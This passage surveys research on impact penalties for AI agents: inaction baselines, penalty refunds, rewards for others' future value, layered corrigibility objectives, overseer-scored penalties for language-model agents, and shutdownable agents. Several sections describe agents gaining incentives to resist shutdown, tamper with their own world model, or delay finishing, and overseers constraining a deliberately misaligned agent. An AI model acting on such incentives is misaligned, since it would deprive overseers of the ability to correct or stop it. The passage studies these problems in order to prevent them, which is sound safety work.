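Burden and colleagues trained their agents without an impact penalty. The agent with the lowest average score, 0.229, completed only 4% of its levels. The most successful agent completed 71% and scored 0.243, while one that acted at random scored 0.688. A low score can therefore mean that the agent accomplishes very little, and the rollout cannot correct for that.

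### Forecasts that can be wrong

Outside a game, nobody has an exact simulator to run for another thousand steps. A longer forecast includes more delayed damage, but also more differences that nobody cares about. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment even an ordinary movement can change the distant future completely. A high penalty weight then stops the agent from doing anything, while a weight low enough to let it move may also permit real damage. Better prediction makes this problem worse, because an agent with a powerful physics engine can foresee more of the consequences of walking across a room.

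They suggest comparing probabilities instead of single predicted futures. Let $p(s_t \mid A)$ be the probability of a state given the agent's actions $A$, averaged over disturbances from elsewhere, and $p(s_t \mid B)$ the probability given the baseline actions $B$. If many other disturbances also affect the weather, the agent's walk should barely change these probabilities, but lighting a fuse would still greatly reduce the probability that the shed is standing. Armstrong and Levinstein had used probabilities for a similar purpose in 2017, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete method that used them this way.

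A mistaken model can also make a dangerous action look harmless. Naiff and Goel note that the agent uses its own model to predict both the baseline and the effects of its actions, which gives it an incentive to alter the model. It could, for example, come to predict that somebody always puts out the fuse. Even without tampering, as the model changes, the agent's measure of impact may drift away from what people mean by "impact". Naiff and Goel find little research on either problem and propose experiments in toy worlds where the agent sees only part of the state and has an imperfect model.

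Naiff and Goel also consider a compromise on the length of the forecast, in which the agent chooses a policy for the next $\tau$ steps and compares it with $\tau$ steps of inaction. With a window of ten steps, the surgical robot can compare a completed operation with an untouched patient, and the agent on its way to the store has a reason to close the door. But the window would end before a 30-step fuse burned down, so the comparison would not include the explosion.

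The compromise depends on the agent keeping to the policy it has chosen. If it plans again after opening the door, the new comparison starts with the door already open, so the agent no longer has a reason to close it. But an agent that keeps to a long plan can't respond to what it learns on the way.

Another way to let temporary effects pass is to refund the penalty when they end. Naiff and Goel describe a measure that Charlie Griffin and colleagues proposed in 2022, which penalizes changes in the distance $d_t$ between the actual state and the baseline. The discounted penalties add up to

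$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t\right) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0$$

Every intermediate distance cancels out. Suppose $d_t$ is 1 while the patient's wound is open and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The first cut receives a penalty of 0.95, the next three actions receive −0.05 each, and the final action receives −1. After discounting, these penalties sum to zero.

With refunds, the robot can operate, and an agent has a reason to close a door behind it. But if people switch the robot off after its second action, a discounted penalty of $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$ remains, so the robot again has a reason to avoid shutdown. Refunds also restore the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

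Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph of the task to decide which effects an agent may undo. The agent should leave alone the effects of reaching the goal, such as the rescued vase, but may undo any others, such as the open door. They leave open how to extend this rule to tasks without a distinct goal state.

They also suggest treating a high penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback. This suits the operation better than any penalty weight. The robot could report that stopping after the first cut would be fatal. A person could then approve the whole procedure without setting the weight so low that it would also permit a killing. The robot has to ask before it starts, though, because waiting for an answer halfway through would be fatal.

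### Tasks that belong to other people

Krakovna and colleagues reward an agent for preserving its own ability to complete future tasks. A robot that can reach the top shelf may therefore leave the salt there, even if the next cook can't reach it. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) reward the agent for what other people or machines will be able to achieve after it finishes.

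Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a set of possible value functions. Each gives the total reward that somebody can expect from a state onward, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right one. When the agent reaches a final state $s'$, its reward for that step is

$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\alpha_2 F(s')$$

where $r_1$ is its ordinary task reward. Before the end it receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's task and the other people count. There are three main choices for $F$:

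- **Average:** $F(s') = \sum_V P(V)V(s')$
- **Worst case:** $F(s') = \min_{V:P(V)>0} V(s')$
- **Loss only:** $F(s') = \sum_V P(V)\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$

In one example, six agents enter a room from different places, and each wants to play with a doll and leave it somewhere for the next. With the average, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst case, it minimizes the distance for the farthest agent. With the loss-only version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would give one of the others a longer walk.

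The first two formulas have no baseline, but the loss-only version uses the starting state. That baseline gave an agent a reason to take the diner's sushi when the penalty measured only the agent's own options. Here the result depends on whose interests the designers include. If the diner's value function is included, taking his lunch lowers it, though other people who want the sushi preserved could still outweigh him.

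*Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a later poster by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, uses four kitchen tasks to compare the average version with a reward modeled on Krakovna and colleagues'. Each pair below gives the extra steps for the first cook and then the next, compared with doing their own tasks from the initial state without considering anyone else.

| Task | No auxiliary reward | Agent's own future tasks | Other people's average value |
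|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

Salad resembles the open door because the remaining ingredients spoil unless the first cook closes the fridge. Either auxiliary reward is enough to make the cook close it. In Peanut, an ordinary cleaning takes one step, but a cook with allergies needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two. A robot without allergies has no reason to take the extra step if it considers only its own future tasks.

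In Cookies, the first cook turns on the oven for the next one. This helps if somebody is about to bake, but it is dangerous if nobody comes. The loss-only version gives no extra reward for such help, because $F$ cannot rise above its value in the starting state.

The change also improves the treatment of delayed damage, if the value functions describe what people will really do. Suppose the owner of a shed gains 1 from it at every step, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The intact shed is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. If the agent leaves a 10-step fuse burning and nobody will put it out, the shed is worth $20(1-0.95^{10}) \approx 8.0$. The loss of 60% matches the loss from a rollout at the end of the task. The future-task reward would fall by no more than 10%, as calculated earlier.

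A value function for other people is, in effect, a forecast of how well they will fare after the agent has stopped. Using one avoids simulating a long series of noops, but somebody still has to predict what everyone else will do. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to obtain a realistic distribution of value functions or how to compare rewards that different people measure on different scales.

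*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) also gives a version that needs less information. It rewards the agent according to how likely it is that, in the final state, people can start the activities they want. Under this version the fuse may incur no penalty, since people can still start using the shed when the agent leaves.

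Switching off an agent destroys its own abilities but may leave other people's intact. If designers treat shutdown as a final state, the auxiliary reward for other people therefore gives the agent no general reason to keep itself running, though the ordinary task reward still can. During an operation, however, a surgical robot has a reason to resist shutdown if nobody can take over, because shutdown would greatly lower the auxiliary reward. If a human surgeon can take over, the patient's expected future remains good and shutdown lowers that reward very little.

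An agent also has a more general incentive to stay on, because if it expects a negative value of $F$, it can postpone it by never reaching a final state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy will eventually finish if there is no discounting, every step of the ordinary task has a negative reward, and a policy that always finishes exists. Under these conditions, running forever would accumulate infinitely negative reward. The proof does not rule out a long but finite delay before shutdown.

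They also describe a version that counts other people's rewards at every step, while the agent is still working. In a crafting game with one key, returning the key reduces the agent's reward by 1 and spares the other player a loss of 90, so the agent returns it once the coefficient on the other player's reward exceeds $1/90$. This version requires designers to know people's rewards, but the agent can no longer escape the consequences of its actions by refusing to finish.

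*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives priority to a constraint that protects others from harm, and the agent uses its own objective only to choose among the actions that remain. AUP and the future-task reward instead protect the agent's own options, through an extra term that the task reward can outweigh.

### Penalties for language-model agents

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), AUP is one of five separate objectives. Deference to people ranks highest, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and finally the task. The weights are far enough apart that a lower objective cannot outweigh a higher one. For an agent that takes a single action, the low-impact term penalizes

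$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i |\bar{u}_i(b') - \bar{u}_i(b)|$$

Here $b$ is the agent's belief about the state before it acts, $b'$ is its predicted belief one step later, and $\bar{u}_i$ is the agent's expected value, under a given belief, of the $i$-th of $k$ auxiliary measures of the state. Nayebi defines inaction as an imaginary action that leaves the state unchanged. The baseline is therefore the current state, and the comparison covers one step and needs no rollout.

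On the winding road, this baseline contains an intact car instead of a wreck, so spilling coffee can incur a penalty. In the sushi restaurant, the dish moves in reality but stays still in the baseline, so an agent with only this penalty could reduce it by stopping the belt. Lighting a fuse is penalized only if it immediately changes one of the auxiliary measures.

Nayebi ranks deference above the low-impact term, so he doesn't rely on that term to make the agent accept shutdown. He also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. To guarantee a benefit in the single-step case, he assumes that people switch the agent off whenever this has the better expected result, and that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. The second assumption would fail for the surgical robot once it had made the first cut.

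AUP's comparison has also reached agents built on language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the auxiliary values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple safety checks. For each action the penalty is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0(s))\right|$$

where $q_i$ is an overseer's score and $a_0(s)$ is a conservative action available in the same state, such as deferring to a person or doing nothing. The definition includes no rollout, so the penalty looks further ahead only if the overseers' scores do.

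The system adjusts its penalty weight after each action by $\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$, where $\ell_t$ is the observed loss, $\alpha$ is the tolerated average loss, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by $0.95\eta$, and 19 harmless actions bring it back down. In tests on a modified set of software repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. The method also reduced ethical violations in text-based games. Violation rates came close to their targets in both settings.

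The guarantee depends on the conservative action being safe. With a large enough weight, the agent always chooses that action. If the action is a noop that crashes the car, each crash raises the weight and makes the agent more likely to choose noops. Designers can avoid this by specifying a different $a_0(s)$ for each state, so that the surgical robot leaves the patient alone before the first cut and continues operating afterwards. But they then have to know how to continue safely from every state, the difficulty Lindner and colleagues identified for tasks needing continuous control.

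Other safeguards for language-model agents rely less on a baseline. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes ToolEmu, a 2024 system in which a language model imitates real software tools so that evaluators can see risky actions without real consequences. This resembles a rollout with an imperfect model, but it isn't meant to compare acting with stopping. Another system, POLAR, blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse. Such a guard could also run into the continuation problem. If an agent has taken a website offline to convert its database, blocking the irreversible conversion may leave the site down.

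A search for tests of inaction rollouts on language-model agents found none.

### Shutdown without an inaction baseline

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Transactions on Machine Learning Research, December 2025), Elliott Thornley and colleagues train agents to have preferences only between trajectories, or courses of events, of the same length. This method involves no comparison with doing nothing. In their gridworlds, an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The training reward shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same trajectory length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random while collecting coins effectively at each length.

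Such an agent should not give anything up to delay shutdown merely because it could achieve more with extra time. This could reduce the incentive, created by rollouts at the end of a task, for a robot to disable its switch to avoid being penalized for an unfinished operation. The agent would still need an impact penalty, because it may break vases on the way to its coins.

It also leaves open whether to begin an operation that somebody may interrupt. The best trajectory that ends after two steps leaves the patient uncut, while the best one that lasts long enough for all five actions cures him. The robot has to decide whether to make the first cut before it knows how long it will have, so designers still need to decide how much weight to give the risk of an interruption.
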